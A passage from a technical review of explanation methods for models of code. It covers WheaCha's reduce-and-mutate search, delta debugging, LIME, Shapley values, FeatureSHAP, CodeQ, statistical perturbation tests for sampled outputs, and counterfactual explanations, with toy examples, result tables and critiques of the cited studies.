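Wang and colleagues add that delta debugging loses its minimality guarantee when the model is non-monotonic. Their table doesn't support this for 1-minimality. Steps 6 to 10 try deleting each of the five tokens on its own, and every deletion fails, so the five tokens are 1-minimal. But when the model is non-monotonic, we can no longer expect a 1-minimal result to be small.

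### Reduce and Mutate

WheaCha works from the bottom up instead. Its first stage, Reduce, turns the method into a list of statements and starts by testing each statement on its own. For each test, it builds one program with only that statement to check sufficiency, and one without it to check necessity. If any statements pass both checks, Reduce returns all of them. Otherwise, it tests pairs, then groups of three, and so on.

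Reduce needs only one round on the addItem method. Statements 1 (`List<Obj> mItems = retQueue();`), 2 and 3 aren't sufficient. Statement 4, `mItems.add(position, genItem());`, is both sufficient and necessary. Reduce keeps testing until it reaches statement 7, the log statement, which fails the necessity test, and then returns statement 4.

Non-monotonic behaviour can cause errors in Reduce too. Statement 4 contains two arguments that the model doesn't need and that might have changed the prediction, though seq-GNN makes the same prediction for the call with and without them. In Reduce, there is little of this irrelevant code, and it always comes from the same statement as the wheat. Irrelevant code has more chances to interfere in ddmin's candidates, because there can be much more of it and it can come from anywhere in the method.

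The second stage, Mutate, trims the surviving statement. It walks through the syntax tree from the leaves up and tries to delete each leaf, keeping a deletion only if the smaller fragment still passes both tests. A node with children stays until its children are gone. Like Perses, Mutate repeats the walk until nothing changes. In the example, it can't delete `mItems` or `add` without losing the prediction. It can delete `position`, which leaves `mItems.add(genItem())`, and then `genItem()`, which leaves `mItems.add()`. If Reduce returns several fragments, Mutate trims each and keeps the shortest.

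When a deletion loses the prediction, Mutate tries a replacement. Suppose the fragment is `foo.bar`, an access to the field `bar` of an object `foo`, and reducing it to `foo` loses the prediction. The model may need the name `bar`, or it may only need an access to some field of `foo`. Deletion removes both the name and the field access, so it doesn't show which one matters. Mutate therefore restores the field access with a name that wasn't in the training data, and tests `foo.oov` (for "out of vocabulary"). If the prediction returns, the model needed the field access but not the name `bar`. In the `addItem` example, Mutate tries this on `mItems` and the prediction is lost again, so the model needs that particular name.

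An explanation such as `foo.oov` is not made entirely of tokens from the original program, so it meets the first condition only loosely. How well the replacement works depends on how the model handles names. A model with a fixed vocabulary treats all unknown words the same, so they carry no information. CodeBERT and today's large language models split names into pieces and can represent any string, so a made-up name may still carry some information. A careful replication on such models would use several replacement names.

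### Explanation sizes and running times

Wang and colleagues ran their tool, HuoYan, on four models. They tested code2vec and seq-GNN, which predict method names, on three Java collections of increasing size. They used C# code for GGNN, the graph network that Allamanis and colleagues built for variable misuse. The fourth model, CodeBERT, generated documentation for Java methods. The baseline was delta debugging.

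| Model and data | Tokens, HuoYan | Tokens, delta debugging | Seconds, HuoYan | Seconds, delta debugging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec, Java-small | 8.5 | 14.2 | 19.8 | 26.5 |
| code2vec, Java-med | 9.9 | 17.1 | 14.4 | 18.2 |
| code2vec, Java-large | 9.6 | 16.2 | 17.7 | 23.3 |
| seq-GNN, Java-small | 6.7 | 12.3 | 10.6 | 7.3 |
| seq-GNN, Java-med | 6.8 | 14.8 | 12.1 | 12.8 |
| seq-GNN, Java-large | 5.7 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 5.3 |
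| GGNN, C# | 6.8 | 14.2 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| CodeBERT, Java | 6.8 | 13.6 | 11.2 | 16.4 |

HuoYan's explanations are at most a little over half as long as those from delta debugging, the baseline. HuoYan found a smaller part for more than 91% of the programs and the same result for the rest. Each method is faster in some comparisons, even though HuoYan's worst-case running time is exponential and delta debugging's is quadratic. The times are close because Reduce rarely had to search far. Across more than a million programs, the smallest fragment never had more than three statements.

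The size of these parts is stronger evidence than the size of a reduced program. Deleting around seven tokens from the full method was enough to change the prediction, so the rest of the code did not contain equally good clues. However, the necessity test counts even a switch from `contains` to `containsExact` as a change, so a very small part can look necessary when two such names have nearly the same score.

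### What the wheat consists of

Wang and colleagues sorted the explanations into three groups. An explanation is lexical if each of its statements is a single name. For a sorting method, the wheat was `swapped;`, the name of a flag that recorded whether the last pass had exchanged anything. For a method called init, it was `init;`, taken from a call to another init inside the body. An explanation is syntactic if at least one statement contains a larger expression, such as `while (!done)` in a method called checkDone. It is semantic if it depends on the extra edges that seq-GNN and GGNN receive along with the syntax tree, such as those linking a variable to the place where the program last wrote to it. The researchers checked for this dependence by removing these edges from the wheat and testing it again.

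| Model | Lexical | Syntactic | Semantic |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec | 50–59% | 41–50% | not applicable |
| seq-GNN | 64–78% | 22–33% | 0.7–2.7% |
| GGNN | 53% | 46% | 0.5% |
| CodeBERT | 49% | 51% | not applicable |

The paper concludes that the wheat is mainly lexical for every model, but syntactic explanations have a slight majority for CodeBERT, and the two groups are practically equal for code2vec on the largest collection. The syntactic explanations also contain many names. For example, the wheat of a method called nextInt is `return parseInt(nextToken());`, where the names probably contribute most to the prediction. The near absence of semantic explanations is more informative. Both graph networks had data flow information in their input, but in at least 97% of cases the smallest sufficient and necessary part didn't depend on it.

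GGNN is the most striking case, because finding a misused variable ought to require knowing where values come from. But the definition always picks the shortest part. If a name and a data-flow link both influence a prediction, and a fragment with only the name passes both tests, the link won't appear in the explanation. The 0.5% is therefore the share of predictions whose shortest explanation needs such a link, and the model may use data flow more often.

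### The brute-force check

Neither stage guarantees the fewest possible tokens. Reduce minimises the number of statements, and one long statement can have more tokens than two short ones. Mutate deletes one leaf at a time, so it can miss tokens that can only be removed together. Wang and colleagues checked 79,208 explanations by testing every selection of tokens from the same method up to the size of the wheat, and never found a smaller part that passed both tests. The search took almost three months, at about 10,000 selections a second on each graphics processor.

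That is a strong result for the methods they tested, but those methods were easy. The researchers chose methods that were short or that had small wheat according to HuoYan, because others would have taken too long. The methods averaged six to eight statements, depending on the model, and the longest had fifteen. Over three months, the researchers' 20 graphics processors could test roughly 20 million candidates per method. That covers every selection of up to eight tokens from a method of 30 tokens, but not from one of 40.

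The check also leaves out two of the four models, GGNN and CodeBERT. The table of selected methods lists only code2vec, code2seq, seq-GNN and a model called extreme, so there is no direct evidence that HuoYan finds the smallest part for GGNN or CodeBERT.

The same table also contradicts the paper's claim that no wheat for any model has more than fifteen tokens. The maximum in the table is seventeen for code2vec and sixteen for code2seq and seq-GNN. The difference is too small to affect any conclusion, but "about fifteen" is safer to quote than "never more than fifteen".

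### When a prediction needs many statements

Reduce is fast only if the model needs few statements. For a method with n statements, of which the smallest suitable fragment contains m, it may have to test every selection of up to m statements. Their number is the sum of the binomial coefficients C(n, k) for k from 1 to m:

| Statements in the smallest fragment | Selections, method of 20 statements | Selections, program of 100 statements |
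|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 210 | 5,050 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 166,750 |
| 5 | 21,699 | about 79 million |
| 10 | 616,665 | about 1.9 × 10¹³ |

At 10,000 candidates a second, the last entry would take more than 60 years on one processor. ddmin would need at most 10,300 tests for the same program, but its result might not be small. HuoYan is fast partly because the models it explains rely on small parts of the program. The search would be impractical for a model that combined evidence from the whole program, so the method works best on the least trustworthy models.

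Wang and Wang (2023), two of the WheaCha researchers, faced the same problem with search time when they studied code2vec and code2seq in *Demystifying What Code Summarization Models Learned*. They looked for "seeds", which are sufficient sets of statements with no smaller sufficient set inside them. They call this second property "necessary", but it doesn't involve deleting anything from the full method. Most seeds had at most two statements, so the search usually took quadratic time.

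A method can have several seeds. In a method named saveBitmapToFile, code2seq needed only the message "save to file succeeded", passed to a function that displays it, to predict the name. The message "save to file failed" was also enough. If either message can replace the other, as A and B could under rule 1 of the toy case, WheaCha would have to look for a larger fragment, perhaps one with both messages. Wang and Wang list the two messages as separate seeds.

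To find further seeds without testing every selection, Wang and Wang delete each seed from the method and run the model on the rest. If the model no longer predicts the name, their algorithm stops, on the assumption that the rest contains no more seeds. This shortcut relies on monotonicity and would fail on seq-GNN's addItem method. Once statement 4 is deleted, the model no longer predicts addItem, so the algorithm would stop and miss the log statement, which is also a seed. Wang and Wang report no violations of monotonicity in their experiments, but they assume it without proof and define it differently, in terms of edits that lead step by step away from a training program.

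### Recent large models

Nobody appears to have repeated the WheaCha experiments on a recent large language model. Researchers working with newer models mostly test only sufficiency, even when they use the word "necessary". For example, Alfageeh and colleagues describe their shortened prompts as the necessary part of the originals, but they never deleted that part from a full prompt to see whether the output changed.

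*On Explaining (Large) Language Models For Code Using Global Code-Based Explanations* (Palacio, Khati and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that explains one generated token at a time. It starts with an empty context and keeps adding whichever input token most raises the probability of the generated token, until the model predicts it. In one example, the tokens that explain a generated `else` include two occurrences of "if" from the English part of the prompt, not from a conditional in the code. This search takes much less computation than testing every possible set of input tokens, but it can miss the smallest set that produces the prediction. The model must also first be trained to handle incomplete contexts.

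The closest thing to a WheaCha experiment on a capable model comes from bug fixing. In *Compressing Code Context for LLM-based Issue Resolution*, Jia, Barr and Mechtaev (2026) gave Qwen3-Coder-30B a bug report, the location of the fault and supporting code from the same project. They searched for the least supporting code with which the model could still write a working patch. Because the model's answers vary, they had it write several patches for each candidate context and accepted the context if at least half the patches passed all the tests. They found a sufficient context for 3,157 bugs. On average, the search reduced the supporting code from 49.6 segments, such as methods and blocks of statements, to about four.

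Testing every selection of up to four segments out of 50 would mean trying as many as 251,175 candidates per bug, with several patches to generate and test for each. Jia and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which combines and varies promising selections, to find a context that led to a working patch. They then shrank that context with ddmin, first by file, then by function, then by block. They needed the genetic algorithm because the full context often didn't lead to a working patch although part of it did. Without it, they found a minimal context for 52.7% fewer bugs. Some of the algorithm's benefit may be luck, since more attempts give a variable model more chances to succeed. Still, the result suggests that extra code can spoil a large model's answer, as an extra `return` spoiled seq-GNN's.

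Jia and colleagues call every remaining segment necessary, because removing it from the shortened context breaks the fix. WheaCha's third condition requires removing the four segments from the full context, which they didn't do. Another of their results suggests that many segments would fail that test. On a benchmark of 500 real bug reports, GPT-5.2 fixed 266 with the full supporting code and 262 with only the report and the fault's location. When a model can fix a bug without any supporting code, that code as a whole isn't necessary. A smaller part of it might still be, if removing only that part leaves code that misleads the model.

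## Scoring each part of the input by removing it

The searches in the last two sections divide a program into code that matters for a prediction and code that doesn't. Attribution methods instead give each part a score that shows how much it contributed to the output or worked against it. To calculate the scores, a researcher removes parts in many combinations and summarises how the output changes. The same line can get a high score with one way of summarising these changes and zero with another.

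### Deleting one part at a time

The simplest attribution score is the drop in the prediction score when one part is missing. If f(P) is the prediction score that the model gives to its original output on program P, part i gets

φ(i) = f(P) − f(P without i)

A negative score means the model was more confident without the part. Scoring a program with n parts takes n + 1 runs of the model. Rabin and colleagues note that researchers in image recognition do much the same when they cover one region of a picture at a time and see where accuracy drops.

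In the toy case from the first section, the model predicts addItem either if at least one of statements A and B is present (rule 1) or only if both are (rule 2). Statement C never matters. Let f be 1 for addItem and 0 for any other name. Under rule 2, A and B each score 1 and C scores 0. Under rule 1, all three score 0 because no single deletion changes the prediction.

These scores don't have to add up to the total change in the output. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) uses an example like rule 2, in which two parts score 1 each although the output changes by only 1 in total. Under rule 1 the total change is also 1, but the scores add up to 0.

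### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, remove several parts at once. Their method, LIME, works on any classifier:

1. Make many variants of the input, each with a random selection of parts removed.
2. Run the model on every variant and record the prediction score.
3. Give each variant a weight, which is larger for variants closer to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the score from which parts are present.

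Write z for a variant, with z(i) = 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is missing. The linear model is g(z) = w(0) + Σ w(i) z(i), and LIME picks the coefficients that minimise

Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z)]², with π(z) = exp(−D(z)² / σ²)

D(z) is the distance between the variant and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The coefficient w(i) is the attribution score of part i. LIME also limits the number of parts with non-zero coefficients so a person can read the result.

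The toy case has only eight variants, so the fit can use all of them. With equal weights, A and B get ½ and C gets 0 under both rules. If each removal halves a variant's weight, A and B get ⅓ under rule 1 and ⅔ under rule 2. As the weighting gets steeper, these coefficients approach the one-at-a-time scores, which are 0 under rule 1 and 1 under rule 2. LIME's scores therefore depend on σ, which the user has to choose.

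A linear model can't express "either" or "both" exactly. With equal weights, g is off by ¼ on each of the eight variants. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the model being explained behaves very non-linearly near the input. They suggest measuring how well g reproduces that model's output on the sampled variants, and that figure is worth reporting with the scores.

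Such scores can reveal problems that a classifier's accuracy doesn't show. In one LIME example, a classifier sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism.

### Shapley values

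The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply it to model inputs under the name SHAP. Imagine building the program from nothing by adding its parts in random order. Each part gets the change in f at the moment it joins, averaged over all possible orders. With n parts, this comes to

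φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every selection S of the other parts, and |S| is the number of parts in it. For statement A in the toy case, there are four selections:

| Already present (S) | Weight | Change from adding A, rule 1 | Change from adding A, rule 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1/3 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1/6 | 0 | 1 |
| C | 1/6 | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 1/3 | 0 | 1 |
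| Weighted sum | | 1/2 | 1/2 |

B also gets ½ under both rules, and C gets 0. Under rule 1, the credit goes to whichever of A and B joins first, and under rule 2 to whichever joins second. The scores are the same under both rules because A joins before B in half the orders and after B in the other half. A programmer who wants to delete the log message B can tell from its score that the message contributes to the name, but not whether deleting it would change the name.

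| Method | A, B, C under rule 1 | A, B, C under rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |
| Linear fit, equal weights | ½, ½, 0 | ½, ½, 0 |
| Linear fit, weight halved by each removal | ⅓, ⅓, 0 | ⅔, ⅔, 0 |
| Shapley values | ½, ½, 0 | ½, ½, 0 |

Computing both Shapley values and one-at-a-time scores would solve the problem in this case. If a part's one-at-a-time score is lower than its Shapley value, another part of the program can substitute for it, and if the score is higher, the part depends on another part to have its effect. The one-at-a-time scores take almost no extra computation, since any exact Shapley computation already includes the single removals.

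An advantage of Shapley values over the other scores is that they always add up to f(P) minus the model's score for an empty input. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other scores of this additive kind satisfy both this condition and two others. The other two are that a missing part gets 0, and that a part's score doesn't fall when the model changes in a way that keeps or increases the part's contribution. Meeting these conditions doesn't guarantee that the scores give a programmer the information they want.

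Lundberg and Lee also show that LIME's linear fit produces Shapley values if it gives a variant with k of n parts the weight (n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)], where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k parts. They call this version Kernel SHAP. Its weights are symmetric, so a variant with one part left counts as much as a variant with one part removed. LIME differs from Shapley values because it gives more weight to variants close to the original, which Kernel SHAP does not do.

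### Choosing what to remove, and how often

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) finds that removal methods differ in how they remove parts of the input, which model behaviour they explain, and how they summarise each part's influence. The three formulas above define only how to summarise the influence.

Deleting a token moves all later tokens forward, which also changes the input to a model that tracks positions. Replacing the token with a mask token keeps the positions intact. CodeBERT was trained with a mask token, but most models that generate text have none, so a researcher has to use padding (filler that normally appears only at the end of short inputs) or some other placeholder. *On the Reliability and Explainability of Language Models for Program Generation* (2023) describes an experiment that replaces the least important tokens with placeholders to preserve the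 format of the code. With any of these methods, the model may be reacting to an unfamiliar input as well as to the missing part.

In theory, SHAP fills the gaps left by removed parts instead of leaving them blank. Lundberg and Lee define the score of an incomplete input as the model's average output over everything that could fill the gaps, given the parts that remain. In practice, they often assume that the parts are independent, so any filler can go with whatever remains. This assumption is poor for code, because a variable's declaration and its uses have to agree.

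The choice of unit matters as much here as it did for reduction. The *Interpreto* software library (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) supports tokens, words and sentences, and uses words by default because fragments of words are hard to interpret. *Can Highlighting Help GitHub Maintainers Track Security Fixes?* (2024) ran LIME separately on the message and the changed code of each commit (a recorded change to a project) to control how many tokens LIME altered in each. It also stopped LIME from selecting tokens without a letter or digit, which makes the highlighting easier to read but hides any reliance on brackets or operators.

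Deleting part of the input can lower one name's probability merely by making another name more likely. By default, Poché and colleagues therefore use logits, the model's scores before it turns them into probabilities. For code2vec, a name's logit is the dot product v · t_name, which doesn't depend on the other names.

The number of samples varies widely. Ribeiro and colleagues mention 5,000 variants per explanation, which took under three seconds for a simple classifier on a laptop. Explaining one prediction of a large image network took about ten minutes. Poché and colleagues say an attribution typically takes 10 to 100 runs of the model. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that fitting LIME's linear model introduces uncertainty that users tend to overlook. A simple precaution is to repeat the procedure with new random removals. If the top-ranked lines change, there were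 too few samples to trust the ranking.

### Scores for generated output

All three formulas need a number f, which a classifier supplies. A model that writes a function or a summary doesn't produce a single label, so researchers have found several other ways to obtain f.

One way is to fix an output and measure how probable it remains. *LLM attribution analysis across different fine-tuning strategies and model scales* (2026) applies this to models that turn building regulations into Python scripts. The researchers remove one word at a time from a rule, leaving out words such as "the", and record how much the log probability of the target script changes. A model's probability for a script T with tokens t₁, t₂ and so on is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens, so

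log P(T | rule) = Σ log P(tⱼ | rule, t₁ … tⱼ₋₁)

A word gets a negative score if the script becomes more probable without it. The method needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't return. It can also understate the input's influence, because the model receives the correct beginning of the script at every step. Once the script starts a loop over all the doors in a building, the rest may be predictable without the word "door" in the rule.

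Another way is to explain each output token separately. This gives a table with a row for every input part and a column for every output token. For a long function, the table is too large to read easily, so Poché and colleagues let the user click on one output token to see only its column.

The third way is to have the model write a new output for each altered input and measure how similar it is to the original output. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) does this for prompts in ordinary language. It tests every version of the prompt with exactly one token missing, plus a random sample of other combinations. A token's score is the average similarity of the outputs when the token is present, minus the average when it is absent. This is simpler than the Shapley formula, which doesn't weight all combinations equally. The method doesn't need token probabilities, but a change of wording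 can lower the similarity even when the content stays the same.

### FeatureSHAP

Vitale and colleagues built FeatureSHAP on TokenSHAP and adapted it to programming tasks. It has three exchangeable components:

- The splitter divides the input into features. For prompts in English, GPT-4.1-mini does the splitting, and the tool checks that the pieces joined together reproduce the prompt exactly. For code, a parser separates the method's signature from its top-level statements.
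- The modifier removes features. The researchers chose plain deletion.
- The comparator measures how similar the new output is to the original. For code it is CodeBLEU, which combines overlapping text, syntax trees and data flow. For summaries it is BERTScore, which compares the meaning of words in context.

Larger units make the search much smaller. An input of 200 tokens has 2^200 possible selections, about 1.6 × 10^60, but grouping the tokens into eight features reduces this to 2^8, or 256.

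In one example, GPT-4.1-nano summarised a method that creates a computing instance and waits for the operation to finish. The signature, `create_instance`, got 45.53% of the total score. A line that only stores the operation's name got 0%, which fits because the summary doesn't mention the name.

For a systematic test, Vitale and colleagues inserted irrelevant text into prompts and checked whether FeatureSHAP gave it a score near zero. They used three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an openly available model, and GPT-4.1-nano. The inserted text was either a nonsensical sentence, such as one about zebras navigating caves by sonar, or a feature borrowed from another prompt in the same benchmark. They kept only cases in which the output stayed exactly the same after the insertion. As baselines they used random scores and, for borrowed text, scores that GPT-5-mini assigned after reading the prompt and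 the output. The table gives the average score of the inserted text, and lower is better:

| Task and model | Nonsense: FeatureSHAP | Nonsense: random | Cases | Borrowed: FeatureSHAP | Borrowed: GPT-5-mini | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, Qwen 3B | 0.011 | 0.168 | 245 | 0.009 | 0.028 | 114 |
| Generation, Qwen 7B | 0.021 | 0.161 | 395 | 0.018 | 0.022 | 210 |
| Generation, Qwen 32B | 0.010 | 0.167 | 341 | 0.018 | 0.025 | 145 |
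| Generation, GPT-4.1-nano | 0.029 | 0.180 | 127 | 0.025 | 0.014 | 54 |
| Summaries, Qwen 3B | 0.049 | 0.173 | 159 | 0.034 | 0.025 | 119 |
| Summaries, Qwen 7B | 0.021 | 0.194 | 284 | 0.019 | 0.026 | 186 |
| Summaries, Qwen 32B | 0.017 | 0.194 | 203 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 143 |
| Summaries, GPT-4.1-nano | 0.034 | 0.181 | 217 | 0.035 | 0.031 | 148 |

FeatureSHAP's median was 0 in every row, and it clearly beat random scores. GPT-5-mini had a lower average in three of the eight rows, but six of the eight comparisons were statistically significant, all in FeatureSHAP's favour.

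### What the noise test leaves out

The filter removes most of the data. Of the 1,140 tasks in the code generation benchmark, between 11% and 35% remained in the test with nonsense, and 5% remained with borrowed text and GPT-4.1-nano. A few prompts dropped out because they had more than twelve features, but most dropped out because the supposedly irrelevant text had changed the output. Developers would most want a score in those cases, to find out whether a stray sentence had made the code worse.

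The filter may also determine the result in advance. The paper reports a sampling ratio of 0 in one place, which in TokenSHAP means that only single removals are tested. Removing the inserted text then restores the original prompt, which the filter has already shown to give the same output. The similarity is therefore perfect, and the inserted text gets the lowest score in the prompt however good the method is. Any higher score would have to come from random variation in the model or from how the tool rescales its results.

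Elsewhere, the paper says the researchers excluded prompts with more than twelve features because exact Shapley values would have taken too long to compute. If they did use exact values, the test is more demanding, but zero is no longer always the right answer, because Shapley values also cover prompts with other features missing. If the task description is removed and only the sentence about zebras is left, the model may well write something about zebras. A correct Shapley value would include this real influence.

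The test doesn't check the scores of the remaining features, so a method could pass by giving the noise 0 and scoring everything else at random. Vitale and colleagues recognise that low scores for noise are necessary but not sufficient. GPT-5-mini came close to FeatureSHAP's results without running the model it was supposed to explain. It could do this by identifying the sentence that didn't belong. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) similarly points out that when a model explains its own answer, the rationale justifies the output but doesn't isolate the inputs that influenced it. A stronger test would insert an instruction with a visible effect, such as a required function name, and check that it gets a high score.

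Vitale and colleagues also surveyed 37 people from their academic network, including 18 doctoral students, 8 master's students and 7 people working in industry. Each saw six explanations of GPT-4.1-nano's output, three for generated code and three for summaries, and rated their faithfulness and usefulness from 1 to 5. The median was 4 for both, although it fell to 3 for the faithfulness of one code generation example. One participant said that the highlighting would lead them to write a better prompt. Another worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well and ignored the others.

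The ratings are reasonable evidence that people found the explanations clear, but weak evidence that the explanations were faithful, because participants could not see what the model relied on. They could only judge whether the highlighted parts looked important to them, and they had no other explanation for comparison.

### CodeQ

FeatureSHAP scores parts of the prompt for the output as a whole. Khati, Velasco and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs*, explain output tokens one by one and then look for patterns across thousands of them. Their tool, CodeQ, uses the greedy search from the previous section, which adds input tokens one at a time. If R is the set of tokens chosen so far, the next choice is the token j that maximises

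P(output token | R with j)

The search stops when the model predicts the output token, and the chosen tokens form its rationale. Under rule 1 of the toy case, the rationale is either A alone or B alone. Under rule 2, neither A nor B helps by itself, so the first choice is arbitrary. If the search picks C first, C stays in the rationale even though it doesn't affect the prediction.

Khati and colleagues chose this greedy search partly for its speed. They estimate that Kernel SHAP needs about 2p + 2,048 runs for an input of p tokens, or 3,048 runs for 500 tokens. The greedy search takes about p runs for each token in the rationale. In their example, the rationale for a generated `else` has seven tokens. Finding a rationale of that size for a 500-token input would take about 3,480 runs, so the greedy search needs fewer runs than Kernel SHAP only for shorter inputs or smaller rationales.

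They applied CodeQ to codeparrot-small, a Python model with 110 million parameters, and to BART-large, a model with 400 million parameters that they trained to write tests for Java methods. They first trained both models further on inputs with randomly missing tokens, which the greedy search requires. Strictly speaking, the explanations therefore describe the retrained models, not the originals. For Python, they used 100 prompts of each of four kinds, ranging from a description alone to a signature with part of the code. They generated 30 outputs per prompt, or 12,000 in total.

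CodeQ then groups the tokens in the rationales into categories such as loops, conditionals, punctuation and, for the English parts, nouns and verbs. Khati and colleagues justify the grouping by a drop in entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a distribution is, from between 18 and 21 bits for single tokens to about 10 bits for categories. Merging items into groups can never raise entropy, and the same number of arbitrary groups could have lowered it just as much, so the drop does little to show that the categories capture real structure, as they take it to.

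The paper's main finding is that codeparrot-small relies on surface syntax far more than on program logic. With a signature and partial code as the prompt, tokens from expressions appeared in rationales about 117,000 times per trial on average and identifiers about 69,000 times, while conditionals appeared 328 times and loops 261 times. These are raw counts, and a program has many more names than loops, so showing a preference for syntax would require dividing each count by how often its category occurs in the prompts. The median probability, which the paper uses to measure influence, was higher for loop tokens (0.092) and conditionals (0.070) than for identifiers (0.065) and expressions (0.060).

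The results for Java tests are more plausible. The method under test had the most influence on the generated test, with an average probability of 0.5. Method signatures had 0.22, the class name 0.14, and the fields of the class only 0.006.

CodeQ's user study had 37 participants (15 researchers and 22 students). They looked at ten outputs, eight of them wrong, and marked the input tokens they thought were responsible. The Jaccard similarity between their tokens and CodeQ's rationales (the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either) was 0.074 for code completion, or about one token in fourteen, and 0.306 for test generation. Even so, 84% of participants thought CodeQ would be useful for interpreting a model's output, though only 52% found its syntax-based diagrams easy to read.

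Khati and colleagues conclude that the model reasons differently from programmers. That may be true, but the greedy search could also have found one of several sufficient sets while the participants marked another. They treat low agreement with their survey participants as a discovery about the model, whereas Vitale and colleagues treat high agreement in their survey as support for their explanations. Both interpretations need independent evidence of what the model used. The same is true of *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers* (2023), which compares 12 ways of measuring what a model attends to when it writes code. The measures based on perturbation matched programmers best. This makes them easier to believe, but it doesn't mean they reflect what the model used more faithfully.

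### When the output varies by itself

Language models usually pick each token at random from a probability distribution, so a single run after each removal mixes the effect of the removal with chance variation. Suppose the similarity between outputs varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.1. The difference between two single measurements then has a standard deviation of 0.14, which could easily hide a real effect of 0.05. Averaging 50 runs with the part and 50 without it reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.02.

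Setting the temperature to 0, as Vitale and colleagues did, makes the model choose the most probable token every time. This removes most of the variation, but not always all of it, and Vitale and colleagues call it only a partial remedy. It also means that the explanation describes the model at a setting that users may not use.

Naudot and colleagues worked out how randomness affects Shapley values. The formula includes the same selection of parts several times, sometimes with a plus sign and sometimes with a minus. These terms normally cancel, so the scores add up to the right total. If the model generates a new output each time a selection occurs, they no longer cancel exactly. An irrelevant part is still guaranteed a score of 0, but only if adding it never changes the measured output, and random variation makes this very unlikely.

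Storing the first output for each selection and reusing it restores the guarantees. It also reduces the number of model runs from about n · 2^n to 2^n, or from 2,048 to 256 for eight parts. However, the explanation then reflects only one random output per selection, which makes the model look more predictable than it is. Averaging over repeated runs represents the model's behavior more accurately, but the total is again only approximately right. In a small experiment where GPT-4.1-mini had to name a disease from a list of symptoms, the scores from stored outputs stayed closest to the ordinary Shapley values, while the one-at-a-time scores fluctuated much more.

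A more direct approach is to compare all the outputs before a change to the input with all the outputs after it. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, treat this comparison as a statistical test that works for any change. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes the same approach, which needs only repeated outputs and a way to turn each one into a vector that represents its meaning. The researcher measures the distances between outputs for the original prompt to see how much they vary without any change. If outputs for the altered prompt are further from the original outputs than those are from each other, the change had an effect.

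In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025), the same researchers turn this into scores for single tokens. They replace a token with a few close neighbours in meaning, generate outputs for each replacement and compute the energy distance:

E = 2 × (average distance between an original and an altered output) − (average distance between two original outputs) − (average distance between two altered outputs)

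E is close to 0 if the replacement made no difference. The method also gives a p-value, which is the probability of seeing a gap this large if the replacement had no effect. In a medical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect, although a plain ranking would have listed them as the most important.

The scores varied greatly between models. The rank correlation between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 was only 0.14 (1 would mean identical word rankings), and the highest for any pair of the seven models was 0.44. Some of this variation is probably noise, since the correlations fluctuated with few samples and stabilized with more. Still, scores computed on a cheap model are a poor guide to those from an expensive one.

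Rauba and colleagues demonstrate the method on legal and medical prompts, and it would need some changes to work on code. Two tokens can be close in meaning but do opposite things, like `<` and `>`, so deleting a whole statement or requirement may be easier to interpret than swapping a token. For generated code, the share of outputs that pass a set of tests is a more useful measure than distance in meaning. With 200 tokens and the usual 5% threshold, about ten would look significant by chance, so the p-values need a correction for multiple comparisons.

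The number of runs grows quickly. Testing eight requirements one at a time, with 50 outputs for each version of the prompt, takes 450 runs. Exact Shapley values with the same number of outputs would take 12,800. Naudot and colleagues note that the computation required is a particular problem for models that reason at length before they answer. For an agent that works on a task for hours, even 450 runs are impractical, and a developer would have to remove only the two or three requirements that look most doubtful.

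## Replacing code until the prediction flips

An attribution score can show a developer which line made a model flag their code, but not what to write instead. A counterfactual explanation is an edited version of the program that changes the model's prediction. Cito, Murali and colleagues developed such explanations at Facebook, where models check code changes alongside human reviewers (*Counterfactual Explanations for Models of Code*, 2021).

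In the paper's main example, a developer edits a function that stores some content and displays a dialog. The edit switches from `genStoreHandle`, which is optimised for the purpose, to the more general `genHandle`, and adds other lines. A model trained on past slowdowns predicts that the change will make the program slower. If `genSimple` replaces `genHandle`, the model no longer predicts this. The developer learns that `genHandle` is the likely cause and can ignore the other new lines. The replacement isn't a repair, though, because nobody has checked that `genSimple` does what the function needs.

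Sometimes one replacement isn't enough to flip the prediction. In a second version of the example, `genSimple` must replace `genHandle` and, further down, `probe` must replace `store`. Cito and colleagues suggest that delta debugging might miss such a pair because other code lies in between. But ddmin can return units that lie apart, as it did with units 3 and 6 in the earlier worked example. The more important difference is that ddmin can only delete code, so it can't produce a replacement.

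### Three conditions

Let π(P) be the edited version of program P, M the model and G the true answer, such as whether a change really slows the program down. Cito and colleagues require three things of a counterfactual explanation:

1. The prediction changes: M(P) ≠ M(π(P)).
2. The true answer changes: G(P) ≠ G(π(P)).
3. The new program is natural, meaning that it comes from the same distribution as the programs the model was trained on.

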